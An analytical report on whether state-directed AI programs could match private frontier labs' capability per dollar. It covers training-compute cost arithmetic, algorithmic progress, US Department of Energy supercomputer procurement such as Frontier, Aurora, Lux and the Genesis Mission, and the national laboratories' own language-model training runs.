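# Could state-directed AI programs match private labs' efficiency at the frontier?

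## State direction, the frontier and how capability per dollar is measured

In a state-directed AI program, a government sets the goals for developing artificial intelligence and provides the main funding, whoever does the work. Governments fund these programs to gain a military or scientific advantage, to become independent of foreign suppliers, or to get a model that serves the national language well. Some people want governments to go further and build the most capable models themselves, which private companies do now. The frontier is the capability of the best AI models publicly available at a given date, and the companies that build these models are called frontier labs. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Whether a state should try to join them depends partly on efficiency, meaning how capable a model it would get per dollar compared with a frontier lab.

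State direction could make an AI program more efficient or less. A government needs no profit, so it can fund a project for a decade and accept losses that would drive investors away. But governments tend to hire on fixed pay scales and buy through slow tenders, and AI moves fast enough that a year's delay can make a plan obsolete. Measuring these effects requires finding out whom real programs managed to hire, how long they took to obtain chips, how much their researchers improved on known methods, and what everything cost.

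### Forms of state involvement

State involvement takes several forms, which differ mainly in who employs the researchers and who loses money when a model performs poorly. The most direct is the state laboratory, such as the US Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. Contractors run most of these, while the government sets their missions and pays for their machines. South Korea has instead set up a contest in which companies compete for state funding, so the researchers remain company employees. A government can also take shares in a private AI company, which gives the company capital and the state some influence but leaves daily decisions to management. Or it can be a customer, paying for access to a model that the company develops using revenue from all its sales.

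This report counts a laboratory or contest of this kind as state-directed. A company with state shareholders qualifies only if the state supplies most of its money and sets its goals, and a company with state customers usually does not qualify. The distinction affects the accounts because, if private investors paid for most of the research behind a model, the public budget shows only part of the model's cost and the state looks more economical than it was. It is just as easy to leave out a cost the state did pay, since an AI project that borrows a supercomputer a ministry bought for physics may record its computing as free.

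### The frontier in December 2026

Private American companies hold the frontier, and Chinese developers follow some months behind. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports scores from charts that Anthropic released on 4 December. The charts use Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many standardized tests into one number. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and its Claude Opus 5.5 scores 177.4, against 176.4 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one, so a gap of three points means little. A high score also doesn't guarantee everyday usefulness. In *AI #197* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged Astra intelligent but in many ways less useful than its predecessors, and he still works mostly with Opus 5.5.

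The labs also have stronger models than the ones they sell. Anthropic's charts include an unreleased model from November that scores 186.3, almost seven points above Fable 5.2. A state program that matched the public frontier would still trail the models the labs' researchers use.

The developers behind these scores use a great deal of hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five developers had at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier division 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. OpenAI's total had grown about seventeenfold in two years. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies, so a government with money could in principle rent chips too, though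 the market is tight. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that hourly chip prices had risen about 30% by May 2026, and cites testimony by OpenAI's president that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the 2025 figure.

### From arithmetic operations to the price of a run

A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text, or token, across trillions of tokens. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two arithmetic operations while the model makes its prediction, and in about four more while the training software works out how to correct it. That gives the usual approximation for training compute, the total number of operations (FLOP):

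training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The formula counts only active parameters because many models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token. It covers only pretraining. Post-training, the later stage that makes a model useful and able to reason, adds more operations. No equally simple formula can count them, because the amount of practice text the model generates varies.

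Operations become money through the chip-hour, one chip running for one hour:

chip-hours = training compute ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600)

cost of the run = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10¹³, or 3 × 10²⁵, FLOP. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and 30% utilization performs about 1.08 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour. The run therefore takes about 28 million chip-hours and costs about $56 million at $2 per chip-hour.

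That figure depends heavily on the assumed chip utilization and rental price. For a comparable calculation, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed pretraining utilization of 15% to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The hypothetical run would cost $36 million at the favorable end of both ranges and $167 million at the unfavorable end. Two programs could therefore train identical models on identical text and report costs that differ by a factor of almost five, purely because one had the engineering skill to use its chips better and rented them for less.

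### The final run and the full cost

Published training costs usually refer to the final training run, which produces the released model. Anthropic, for instance, put the cost of training Claude 3.7 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars, according to a note that Willison (2025) reproduced. Before the final run, a developer also pays for smaller-scale experiments, synthetic training text, and models it never releases.

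Denain and Wu compared the two quantities for three companies. They took research and development (R&D) spending on computing from stock-market filings by two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, and from an earlier estimate for OpenAI. They used the formula above to calculate the cost of the final runs.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share that went to final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
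| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The final runs accounted for between a tenth and a quarter of spending, at companies of very different sizes. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model whose training compute is uncertain; without that model, the share falls to roughly 12%. The percentages measure spending, not operations performed. Experiments keep chips less busy than a long final run does, so they probably account for a smaller share of operations than of spending.

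If the hypothetical $56 million run used a tenth of its developer's research computing, all of that computing would cost around $560 million, excluding salaries and data. Not all of that cost should be counted toward one model, since some experiments help only later models. But a program building only one model can't simply skip the research unless someone else has already done it.

Inference, or running finished models for users, takes another large part of a lab's computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. If final runs again took a tenth of the R&D half, they accounted for about 5% of OpenAI's chip spending that year. Inference is not a cost of producing the model, so it does not belong in a comparison of capability per dollar. But it brings in the revenue that pays for the next round of research, and a state program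 without customers would have to get that money from its treasury every year.

Idle hardware is the cost most easily missed in public accounts. A lab that rents chips by the hour sees the waste on its invoice, while a government that buys a machine pays the same whether or not anyone uses it. If the machine is idle half the time, each useful chip-hour costs twice as much. Delays also reduce what the money buys. Epoch AI notes that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that pace, a machine whose design the buyer fixed two years before it starts work delivers about 40% less computing per dollar than one designed around current chips. Public salaries are lower, but they save money only if the people who accept them are as productive as private lab staff.

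### Why followers look cheap

A program that reaches a capability some months after the frontier labs will nearly always have used less compute. Much of the saving comes from improvements in methods and training data, which reduce the operations needed for the same result every year, rather than from how well the program was managed.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured how fast the requirement falls. They first placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. Then they modeled capability as

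capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k expresses how much capability extra compute buys and b stands for the quality of the methods. To estimate k they looked inside three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because Meta had trained the members of each family with one recipe at different sizes. The average was 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing the second number by the first and taking the exponential gives e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The compute needed for a fixed capability falls about sixfold a year.

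A program that is m months behind therefore needs less compute by a factor of 6^(m/12). For eight months that is 6^(8/12), about 3.3.

Suppose a frontier lab trains the invented model in January using 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a public program releases an equally capable one in September. With average progress in methods, the public program should need about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 8.4 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, its training run would cost $17 million, compared with the lab's $56 million. The program could truthfully announce that it had matched the lab's model for less than a third of the price, although it had only kept up with the general trend. If it had used 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it could still claim to have halved the lab's compute, even though it had used two thirds more than expected from the trend.

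The sixfold annual decline is in the compute required, not in chip prices or salaries. If the hourly price of chips rose by 30% between January and September, the follower's run would cost $22 million, and the leader's bill would be 2.5 times the follower's instead of 3.3 times.

The factor of six is also imprecise. The estimates from the three model families range from no decline to a fiftyfold decline a year, which means a factor between 1 and about 14 for a lag of eight months. Ho and colleagues also assumed the same rate of progress at every scale of training because they lacked the data to test this. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that this assumption may be wrong because many improvements do little in small runs and a lot in large ones. He gives the made-up example of a design that saves 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP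 and makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. A public program that trains far below the scale of the frontier labs may therefore get much less than the average benefit.

How much compute a follower saves also depends on which improvements reach it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year, to the core learning algorithm, meaning the network's architecture, the way it splits up text and the procedure that adjusts its parameters. A program that picked up only this kind of progress over eight months would save about a sixth of its compute, compared with more than two thirds at the sixfold rate. The factor of 3.3 is best read as a correction for a follower that has kept up with the field's methods in general.

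Followers may also spend less on experiments. Denain and Wu list several ways in which knowledge travels: publications, rumors, close study of a released model's behavior, and simply knowing that something is possible. A follower can also train on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. Anthropic says that MiniMax drew more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to do this. If these shortcuts work, a lagging company should use a larger share of its research computing for final training runs. MiniMax fits that pattern but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to tell. The sixfold estimate doesn't cover distillation, because Ho and colleagues removed distilled models from their data. A program that relies on distillation spends less partly because another developer spent more to build the stronger model.

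### Money without methods

How much a government could achieve with money alone depends on how much of a frontier model's capability comes from compute and how much from technique. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. It discusses pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed as a basis for common limits on AI development. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years, so a model's total training compute is now a poor guide to its strength. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports.

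The limit includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a comment that "most" means the largest Claude models could have used more.

With the round figures from the example above, 10²⁶ FLOP take about 93 million chip-hours and cost about $185 million. Post-training achieves lower utilization than pretraining, so a run with a lot of it could cost two or three times as much. Even that is small compared with Anthropic's total spending. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Kaplan thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it didn't limit the speed of its own research. He still calls compute perhaps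 the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and post-training use so much of it.

Many governments could afford a final run on this scale, but the methods needed to produce a frontier model may not be within their reach. Inverting the follower's factor gives a rough estimate of how much more compute a program needs without them. A program whose methods are a year out of date needs about six times the compute for the same capability, and one that is two years behind needs 36 times. For the invented model, the cost rises from $56 million to about $330 million and then to $2 billion. Two billion dollars buys a billion chip-hours, or almost fourteen months on 100,000 chips. A rich state could afford that, but it would reach the same capability only if more compute can make up for the missing methods.

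Judging by the labs' own records, large-scale pretraining alone often isn't enough to reach the frontier. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had practically the same pretraining loss, yet 机器之心 gives their scores on Anthropic's index as 130, 132.9 and 140.5. The gains came from later training. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text clearly better than the company's reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. A buyer who knew only how to pretrain on a large scale would have ended up with something like GPT-4.5. The later training depends on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and a scoring program rewards its successes. Anthropic runs thousands of these practice environments, and a carelessly designed reward in one can teach the model bad habits. A team can read about the technique in a paper, but it has to build and debug the environments itself.

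Spending more on experiments has a related limit. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Karthik Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in methods is proportional to (labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45. Under this formula, a program that multiplies its research computing by ten but keeps the same team progresses only 2.8 times as fast. To double its pace by adding only chips, it would need 4.7 times as many. The exponents are a modeling choice, but it is hard to dispute that somebody has to think of experiments worth running.

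A government in this position can hire people who know the methods at market salaries, pay a company to apply them at a profit, or wait for the methods to spread. Waiting is cheapest because the compute bill falls about sixfold a year, but a program that waits is by definition not at the frontier.

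## US national laboratories: how long their supercomputers take to buy and build

A government that wants to train its own AI models first needs chips. The US Department of Energy (DOE) has bought large computers for its national laboratories for decades, and several have led the Top500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers. Its purchases are a fair test of how fast a state can get hardware and whether being slow has any benefits.

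### Frontier, from the first request to the first users

Frontier, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, was the first machine on the Top500 to pass one exaflop, or 10¹⁸ calculations per second, in the high-precision arithmetic used for scientific simulation. The request for proposals came out in 2018. Frontier entered the ranking in June 2022, and the laboratory opened it to the full range of users in spring 2023.

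DOE treats a purchase of this size like a construction project, with formal approvals along the way. The first approval is for mission need: officials must agree on what scientific work the existing machines cannot do before anyone picks a product. This prevents a laboratory from choosing a machine first and justifying it afterwards.

The next step is competitive bidding. Oak Ridge sought bids jointly with Argonne and Lawrence Livermore, and in 2019 DOE chose a Cray design with AMD chips. HPE bought Cray soon afterwards. Open bidding protects public money against favoritism and inflated prices, but taking part is expensive. Glenn Lockwood's *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or...* (2024) describes requests with dozens of pages of technical requirements, which tie up many different experts. Vendors also have to quote prices for technology beyond any credible product plan.

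Most of the remaining time went into development, because the chips DOE had ordered did not exist yet. The department often pays vendors for part of this engineering, which lets it ask for features that simulations need. The chips are also still new when the machine arrives, even though the contract is years old. During development, scientists adapt their programs to the design so that the machine can do useful work from the start.

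The laboratory must have enough power and cooling ready before installation, or the cabinets will stand idle. Frontier's cabinets arrived in the second half of 2021, and engineers then spent months replacing faulty parts and getting the whole machine to run at once. In the last stage, acceptance, the laboratory runs its own scientific programs for an extended period to check that the results are correct, that the speed matches the contract and that the machine doesn't crash too often. Without this test, the laboratory might pay in full for a computer that ranks well but performs poorly in daily use.

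### Aurora and the risk of ordering unfinished chips

Aurora, at Argonne near Chicago, went much worse. DOE announced it in 2015 as a 0.18-exaflop machine, due in 2018 and built around a planned Intel processor. Intel canceled that processor. DOE and Intel then agreed on a far larger design for 2021, but Intel also had trouble manufacturing the new chip, and installation didn't finish until 2023. Aurora finally passed one exaflop on the 63rd Top500 list, with a score of 1.012 (AIwire, 2026). That list appeared in mid-2024, six years after the original delivery date.

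The Aurora machine DOE eventually got was more than five times as fast as the one it first ordered. But Frontier went through the same kind of procedure and took about half as long, so the approvals alone can't explain Aurora's delay. A contract for a future chip ties the buyer to one vendor's engineering, and federal review can't help if that engineering fails. A company renting standard chips by the hour could have switched suppliers.

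### What the extra years bought

Lockwood wrote his essay in November 2024, after leaving a DOE laboratory for the AI infrastructure industry. He was responding to the department's call for comments on FASST, a proposed AI program with an initial budget of $12 billion. He pointed out that Oak Ridge took four years to get from Summit, a machine of a few hundred petaflops (thousandths of an exaflop), to Frontier, while Microsoft made the same step in less than two. Elon Musk's xAI, working with Nvidia, had an exascale machine running its first job less than three weeks after the first rack arrived.

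The xAI figure covers only the final step, so it shouldn't be compared with Frontier's four years. xAI took 122 days in all to build the first phase of that machine, Colossus in Memphis, inside an existing factory. The comparable stage at Oak Ridge, from the arrival of the cabinets to the first Top500 result, took most of a year. Private builders were still roughly twice as fast or better on both comparisons. They bought chips that Nvidia was already producing in volume, and they didn't need to satisfy scientists from dozens of fields.

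Lockwood then considers two other schedules for Frontier. With a 2020 deadline, Oak Ridge would have received a smaller machine but gained two years of research on it. If it had waited until 2020 to start buying and kept the 2022 date, it could have chosen among products that vendors were about to release, with fewer risks and contract changes. He leaves open whether either schedule would have been better, and concedes that DOE's cautious method gets more performance for its money. AI companies accept a worse price because they expect earlier results to be worth more than the savings.

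A defender of the slow method could argue that it lets the government influence which chips get made. Oak Ridge National Laboratory says Titan, in 2012, was the first supercomputer to use graphics chips on a large scale, and Summit, in 2018, was the first with high-bandwidth memory. Lockwood doubts that this influence extended to AI. Summit was also the first flagship machine with Nvidia's tensor cores, the circuits AI training now depends on, yet its launch announcement didn't mention them. By 2024, four customers supplied almost half of Nvidia's quarterly revenue, each buying more than DOE's computing programs could afford.

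In *Ride the Wave, Build the Future*, the scientific computing researchers Dongarra, Reed and Gannon argue that laboratories can no longer steer the market by ordering the earliest and largest examples of new technology, especially under current procurement rules. Some of the best hardware isn't for sale, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft design their own AI chips.

### How far the public machines have fallen behind

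Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, counting a system only if it had at least 1% of the performance of the leading one at the time. Companies owned about 40% of the total performance in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The performance of the leading company systems grew 2.7 times a year, compared with 1.9 times for the leading public ones. In March 2025 the largest known public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore, had 22% of the performance of Colossus.

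The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, so adding one system can noticeably change the public and private shares. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the missing capacity is probably mostly private, and the true private share in 2025 was, if anything, higher than the dataset shows.

At these growth rates, a long wait for a machine greatly reduces its performance relative to company systems. At 2.7 times a year, the performance of the leading company system grows about 53-fold in four years. If a laboratory ordered a machine ten times as powerful as today's leader and waited four years for it, the machine would have about a fifth of the new leader's performance on delivery. If it arrived after one year, it would be almost four times as powerful as the leader at that time.

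The public machine may still have cost less for its performance. DOE agreed in 2019 to pay about $600 million for El Capitan, which performs about 4.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, or 22% of Colossus's 2 × 10²⁰. That is about $14 for each trillion operations per second. Pilz and colleagues put the hardware cost of Colossus at $7 billion, or $35 per trillion. Their cost estimates can be wrong by a factor of three, enough to erase the difference, and DOE's price may leave out development that it paid for separately. Still, the comparison is consistent with Lockwood's concession about price, and Pilz and colleagues also think that public projects often get larger discounts.

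The deal depends on ordering chips before they are available. El Capitan's chips were new when it opened, so DOE didn't lose value by installing an outdated design, but ordering them early meant taking the kind of risk that had gone wrong with Aurora.

The gap in size has since widened. Epoch AI lists a plan for Colossus 2, also in Memphis, which would have 550,000 Nvidia chips and perform an estimated 1.4 × 10²¹ operations per second at 16-bit precision. El Capitan can perform about 3% as many. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reported in September 2026 that xAI, now called SpaceXAI, planned to add 660,000 chips that year, which would bring its total to nearly 1.44 million.

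### Machines designed for simulation

Part of the gap comes from what the laboratories want their machines to do. Simulating a reactor or a nuclear weapon takes long chains of calculations in which rounding errors can build up, so scientists store each number in 64 bits. Neural networks tolerate much less precise numbers, so developers train them with 16 or 8 bits. A chip can do far more of these lower-precision calculations with the same circuits and power.

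Chip designers have followed the larger market. Dongarra and colleagues compare three generations of Nvidia chips, from the H200 to the Vera Rubin of 2026. Peak 64-bit performance fell from 67 trillion to 33 trillion operations per second, while peak 16-bit performance rose from 989 trillion to 4,000 trillion, increasing the ratio between them from about 15 to about 120. A laboratory that insists on strong 64-bit hardware therefore has fewer products to choose from and buys capability that AI training hardly uses.

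Lockwood thinks DOE accepts this requirement too easily. He wants scientists to ask first what it would take to get the result in 16-bit arithmetic. Dongarra and colleagues describe methods that do most of a calculation in low precision and correct the result with a little high-precision work. DOE has not given up the requirement, and AMD promises full 64-bit hardware in Discovery, the next large machine at Oak Ridge.

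National laboratories also share their machines among many research groups, which apply for computing time. A frontier lab can give most of a cluster to one training run for months. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters in 54 days on a machine that Lockwood puts at about 0.95 exaflops in 64-bit arithmetic. He estimates that the Frontier supercomputer would have needed at least three to six months of uninterrupted work to train the same model. No other scientist could have used Frontier during that time, and that loss to research would matter even if the laboratory charged nothing for the run.

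Power is another limit. A company can build a data center in a few months, according to Dongarra and colleagues, but a larger grid connection can take much longer because it needs permits and heavy construction. The electricity available to a machine is often fixed years before the machine is designed. Laboratories are also tied to their existing campuses, whereas companies can look for sites with spare power or install their own gas turbines. SpaceXAI is building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant for its new chips, while Summit, the leading AI supercomputer of 2019, needed 13 megawatts.

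### Buying with Nvidia, AMD and Oracle

In October 2025 DOE announced a faster way to buy supercomputers, in which technology companies would pay part of the cost of new machines in return for a share of the computing time. The change came partly from dissatisfaction within the laboratories. Telecom Live's *To meld AI with supercomputers*, a repost from the New York Times, describes how Argonne's Rick Stevens watched companies install large AI systems in months while government laboratories often took five years or more.

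The deals cover four main machines. Two will be at Oak Ridge, with AMD chips and HPE hardware, and two at Argonne, with Nvidia chips and Oracle as a partner. DOE wants them for the Genesis Mission, its program for applying AI to science and national security.

| Machine | Laboratory | Chips | Promised for | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | more than 4,000 from AMD | early 2026 | in operation by November |
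| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 from Nvidia | first half of 2026 | in planning in late June |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | next-generation AMD | 2028 | not yet due |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 from Nvidia | after Equinox | in planning in late June |

Lux is the best evidence that the state can now buy supercomputers faster. Converge Digest's *HPE to Build Discovery Supercomputer and Lux AI Cluster for ORNL* (2025) gave early 2026 as its start date, which the builders missed. In July, AMD still described the machine as under construction, and StorageNewsletter's *AMD AAI 2026* (2026) said the first funded projects would start in October. Lux entered the Top500 in 14th place on 16 November, and four days later Amir (2026), in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, reported that the first Genesis Mission supercomputer was live. Even with the delay, this was less than thirteen months after the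 announcement, whereas Frontier took about four years from the request to its first ranking.

However, the two purchases also differ in hardware and size. As Lockwood had recommended, Lux uses a chip that AMD was already selling when DOE announced the deal. Lux is also small, with less than a quarter of El Capitan's AI performance. Its peak of 20 exaflops at 8 bits corresponds to about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Among the five large AI developers whose capacity Epoch AI estimated for the end of 2025, the smallest had about 600,000. DOE has shown that it can buy a modest cluster in about a year, but not yet that it could do the same with a frontier-sized one.

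Equinox, with more than twice as many chips, has gone less well. NVIDIA (2025) expected it to be available in the first half of 2026. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) promised delivery in 2026, with construction to begin immediately. In late June, Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still described both Equinox and Solstice as "in the planning stages". If Lux was the first Genesis machine to go live, Equinox had not opened by 20 November.

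Solstice would be a much harder test than either of them. It would have 100,000 chips, about as many as the first phase of Colossus, which xAI switched on in 2024. Supply Chain Connect's *NVIDIA & Oracle Team Up to Build AI Supercomputer* reports that industry investment will help pay for it. Until Solstice opens, Oracle is to give DOE's researchers access to existing Nvidia chips. Renting avoids the procurement delay, so a state that mainly wants to train a model soon might do better to rent more and build less.

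### Who pays for Lux, and who gets to use it

The partnerships make it harder to determine what the public pays. Lux and Discovery together account for $1 billion of public and private investment. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, AMD invests in Lux alongside DOE, and the laboratory operates the machine for the department. Half of the computing time goes to the Genesis Mission and half to paying users, including AMD, which will use its time for development and testing and pass some on to new partners. In its description, Oak Ridge does not specify how AMD and DOE split the construction cost or who owns the hardware.

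Lockwood understands that AMD pays roughly the running cost for its time on Lux. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's original announcement, *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025), included Oracle's cloud as part of Lux, but Lockwood noticed that references to Oracle disappeared around early 2026. A partner can evidently leave such a deal, or change its role, within months.

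Shared funding doesn't necessarily make computing cheaper for the government. If AMD paid half the cost of a machine and took half the computing time, DOE would pay as much per hour as it would for a machine of its own. DOE's initial bill would be smaller, and it might get the machine sooner because AMD would be eager to show off its chips. But DOE would have only half the machine's capacity for large projects.

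Lux offers 3.5 million node-hours a year, and each node has eight chips, so users share 28 million chip-hours. Its chips can each perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits. At 30% utilization, the final training run of the invented model, which needs 3 × 10²⁵ operations, would take about 11 million chip-hours. That is 40% of a year's supply and nearly 80% of the Genesis Mission's half, not counting experiments. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the level that most Claude models of 2026 stayed under, would need 37 million chip-hours, more than the whole machine provides in a year.

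### The whole department against one private site

Idaho National Laboratory's *About the Genesis Mission* gives DOE's machines a combined total of more than 4 zettaflops, or 4 × 10²¹ operations per second, at low precision, with a power demand of about 230 megawatts. This total probably includes machines that don't exist yet. El Capitan contributes about 90 exaflops at 8 bits and Lux 40 at 4 bits, together about 3% of the total. El Capitan was the largest known public machine in 2025, and the department would need dozens more like it to reach 4 zettaflops. Solstice alone could add almost one zettaflop at 4 bits, and DOE has other systems on order. For instance, the department's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (July 2026) presented plans for two machines at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

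Even the full 4 zettaflops would not match the largest private site, Colossus 2, as planned. Epoch AI's figures for that site imply 2.8 zettaflops at 8 bits, or about 5.5 at 4 bits if halving the precision doubles the speed. Power is simpler to compare because it doesn't depend on precision. In its September 2026 ranking of the largest AI data centers, Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2 was already operating with 946 megawatts for its computing equipment, about four times the figure for all of DOE's supercomputers combined. DOE's machines are also spread across laboratories around the country and could not easily work together on one training run.

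## US national laboratories: what they have trained, from Frontier to the Genesis Mission

The national laboratories already own machines that could train a strong language model. Aurora has 63,744 Intel chips, each capable of up to 458 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, according to *AERIS* (2025), a paper on an Earth-system model that Argonne trained there. At 30% utilization, all of Aurora would take about 40 days to perform the 3 × 10²⁵ operations needed to train the hypothetical frontier model. The language models the laboratories have trained from scratch are far smaller, more because of software, scheduling and priorities than because of the number of chips.

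### A trillion parameters on Frontier

In late 2023, Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues at Oak Ridge tested how well Frontier could train a model with a trillion parameters (*Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*). They adapted a standard training program from Nvidia's chips to Frontier's AMD chips, then looked for the most efficient way to divide the work.

Training a trillion-parameter model takes at least 14 terabytes of memory, or 14 bytes per parameter, because the computer has to store each parameter, the latest correction to it and a running average of earlier corrections. Each AMD card on Frontier contains two processors with 64 gigabytes each, so a single copy of the model occupies about 220 processors.

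The team divided the calculation in several ways at once. Tensor parallelism splits each layer of the network among processors, which must exchange results at every layer. Lockwood (2024), in *A closer look at "training" a trillion-parameter model on Frontier*, points out that processors ran at half speed when a layer was split across more processors than the fastest connections linked. Pipeline parallelism works like an assembly line, with each group of processors holding a few consecutive layers and the text passing through in small pieces. With p groups and m pieces, the time lost while the line fills and empties is about (p − 1)/m of the working time, so 16 groups handling 160 pieces lose about 9%. Data parallelism runs several copies of the model on different text and averages their corrections.

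With the best combination, 3,072 processors, about 4% of the machine, reached 31.96% of their theoretical speed on the trillion-parameter model. Utilization was higher for smaller models, at 36.14% for 175 billion parameters and 38.38% for 22 billion. In Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Going big*, Feiyi Wang, one of the researchers, called the efficiency "decent but not decent enough" because about 70% of the computing power went unused. But Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% for pretraining at commercial developers, which puts Oak Ridge's trillion-parameter result near the top of that range. Oak Ridge held that level only in short tests, and a run lasting months would lose additional time to hardware failures and to saving its progress.

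Some news stories reported that Oak Ridge National Laboratory had trained a trillion-parameter model, which Lockwood calls a misreading. The training lasted a few hours and covered about 100 million tokens, which the laboratory says is a ten-thousandth of the necessary data. That is also one 200,000th of the 20 trillion tokens that Dash and colleagues use as an example. At the utilization they reached, training on all 20 trillion would have taken their 3,072 processors about 20 years, or the whole of Frontier about ten months. The team wanted to develop a recipe that later users of the machine could follow, and never meant to finish a model.

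### AuroraGPT

Argonne did want a finished model. *AuroraGPT* (Thakur, 2025) describes the goal as a large model that could reason scientifically and produce new insights. TechRadar's *The GPT to rule them all* reported that researchers had begun training a trillion-parameter science model, at first on 256 of Aurora's roughly 10,000 nodes. In March 2024, slides by Argonne's Ian Foster (Foster, 2024) showed a planned series of models, from 1.5 billion parameters through 70 billion and 200 billion to a trillion. Argonne's internal research fund paid for the project.

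For an early version, the team adjusted the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 design to suit Aurora's chips and trained the model on 2 trillion tokens, according to Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *AuroraGPT*. *Production Pre-Training at Scale* (Foreman, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent run, the longest so far, in which Argonne trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 7.77 trillion tokens, starting with general text and ending with mathematics and code. That run took about 9.3 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/320 of what the hypothetical frontier model needs. All of Aurora could do that many operations in three hours at 30% utilization.

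Foreman (2026), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, gave the status of the main runs on 3 August 2026:

| Parameters | Nodes | Tokens processed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion (older software) | 256 | 7.77 trillion | finished |
| 2 billion (newer software) | 256 | 4.67 trillion | finished |
| 20 billion | 512 | 605 billion | 13% complete |
| 20 billion | 256 | 159 billion | 3% complete |
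| 80 billion | 512 | very few | failed at step 14 |

The team tried to train the 80-billion-parameter model with three methods of updating its parameters. All three produced invalid numbers within 14 steps, and the longest attempt used about 6,100 node-hours. Foreman blames the limited precision of 16-bit numbers in a network with such wide layers. His remedy is to increase the size of the updates more slowly at the start of training and to cap the largest ones.

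Much of the delay came from software. When the project began, only one suitable training program ran at scale on Intel's chips. The team later moved to a newer program from the developers of PyTorch, the most widely used AI software. That program changes so often that Argonne merged updates into its own version 46 times in seven weeks, and any of them could have altered the results.

The team took a long time to notice that storing the main copy of the parameters as 16-bit numbers kept some of them from changing. These parameters start at 1.0, where neighboring numbers in this format are about 0.008 apart. Each correction was only about 0.000016, so the computer rounded it away, and the parameters still had their starting values after 17,400 steps. The model's text prediction improved normally during this time, but it scored 27% on a test of school science questions, about as well as guessing.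 After the team switched the main copy to 32 bits, a 20-billion-parameter model reached 44% on the same test within 800 steps.

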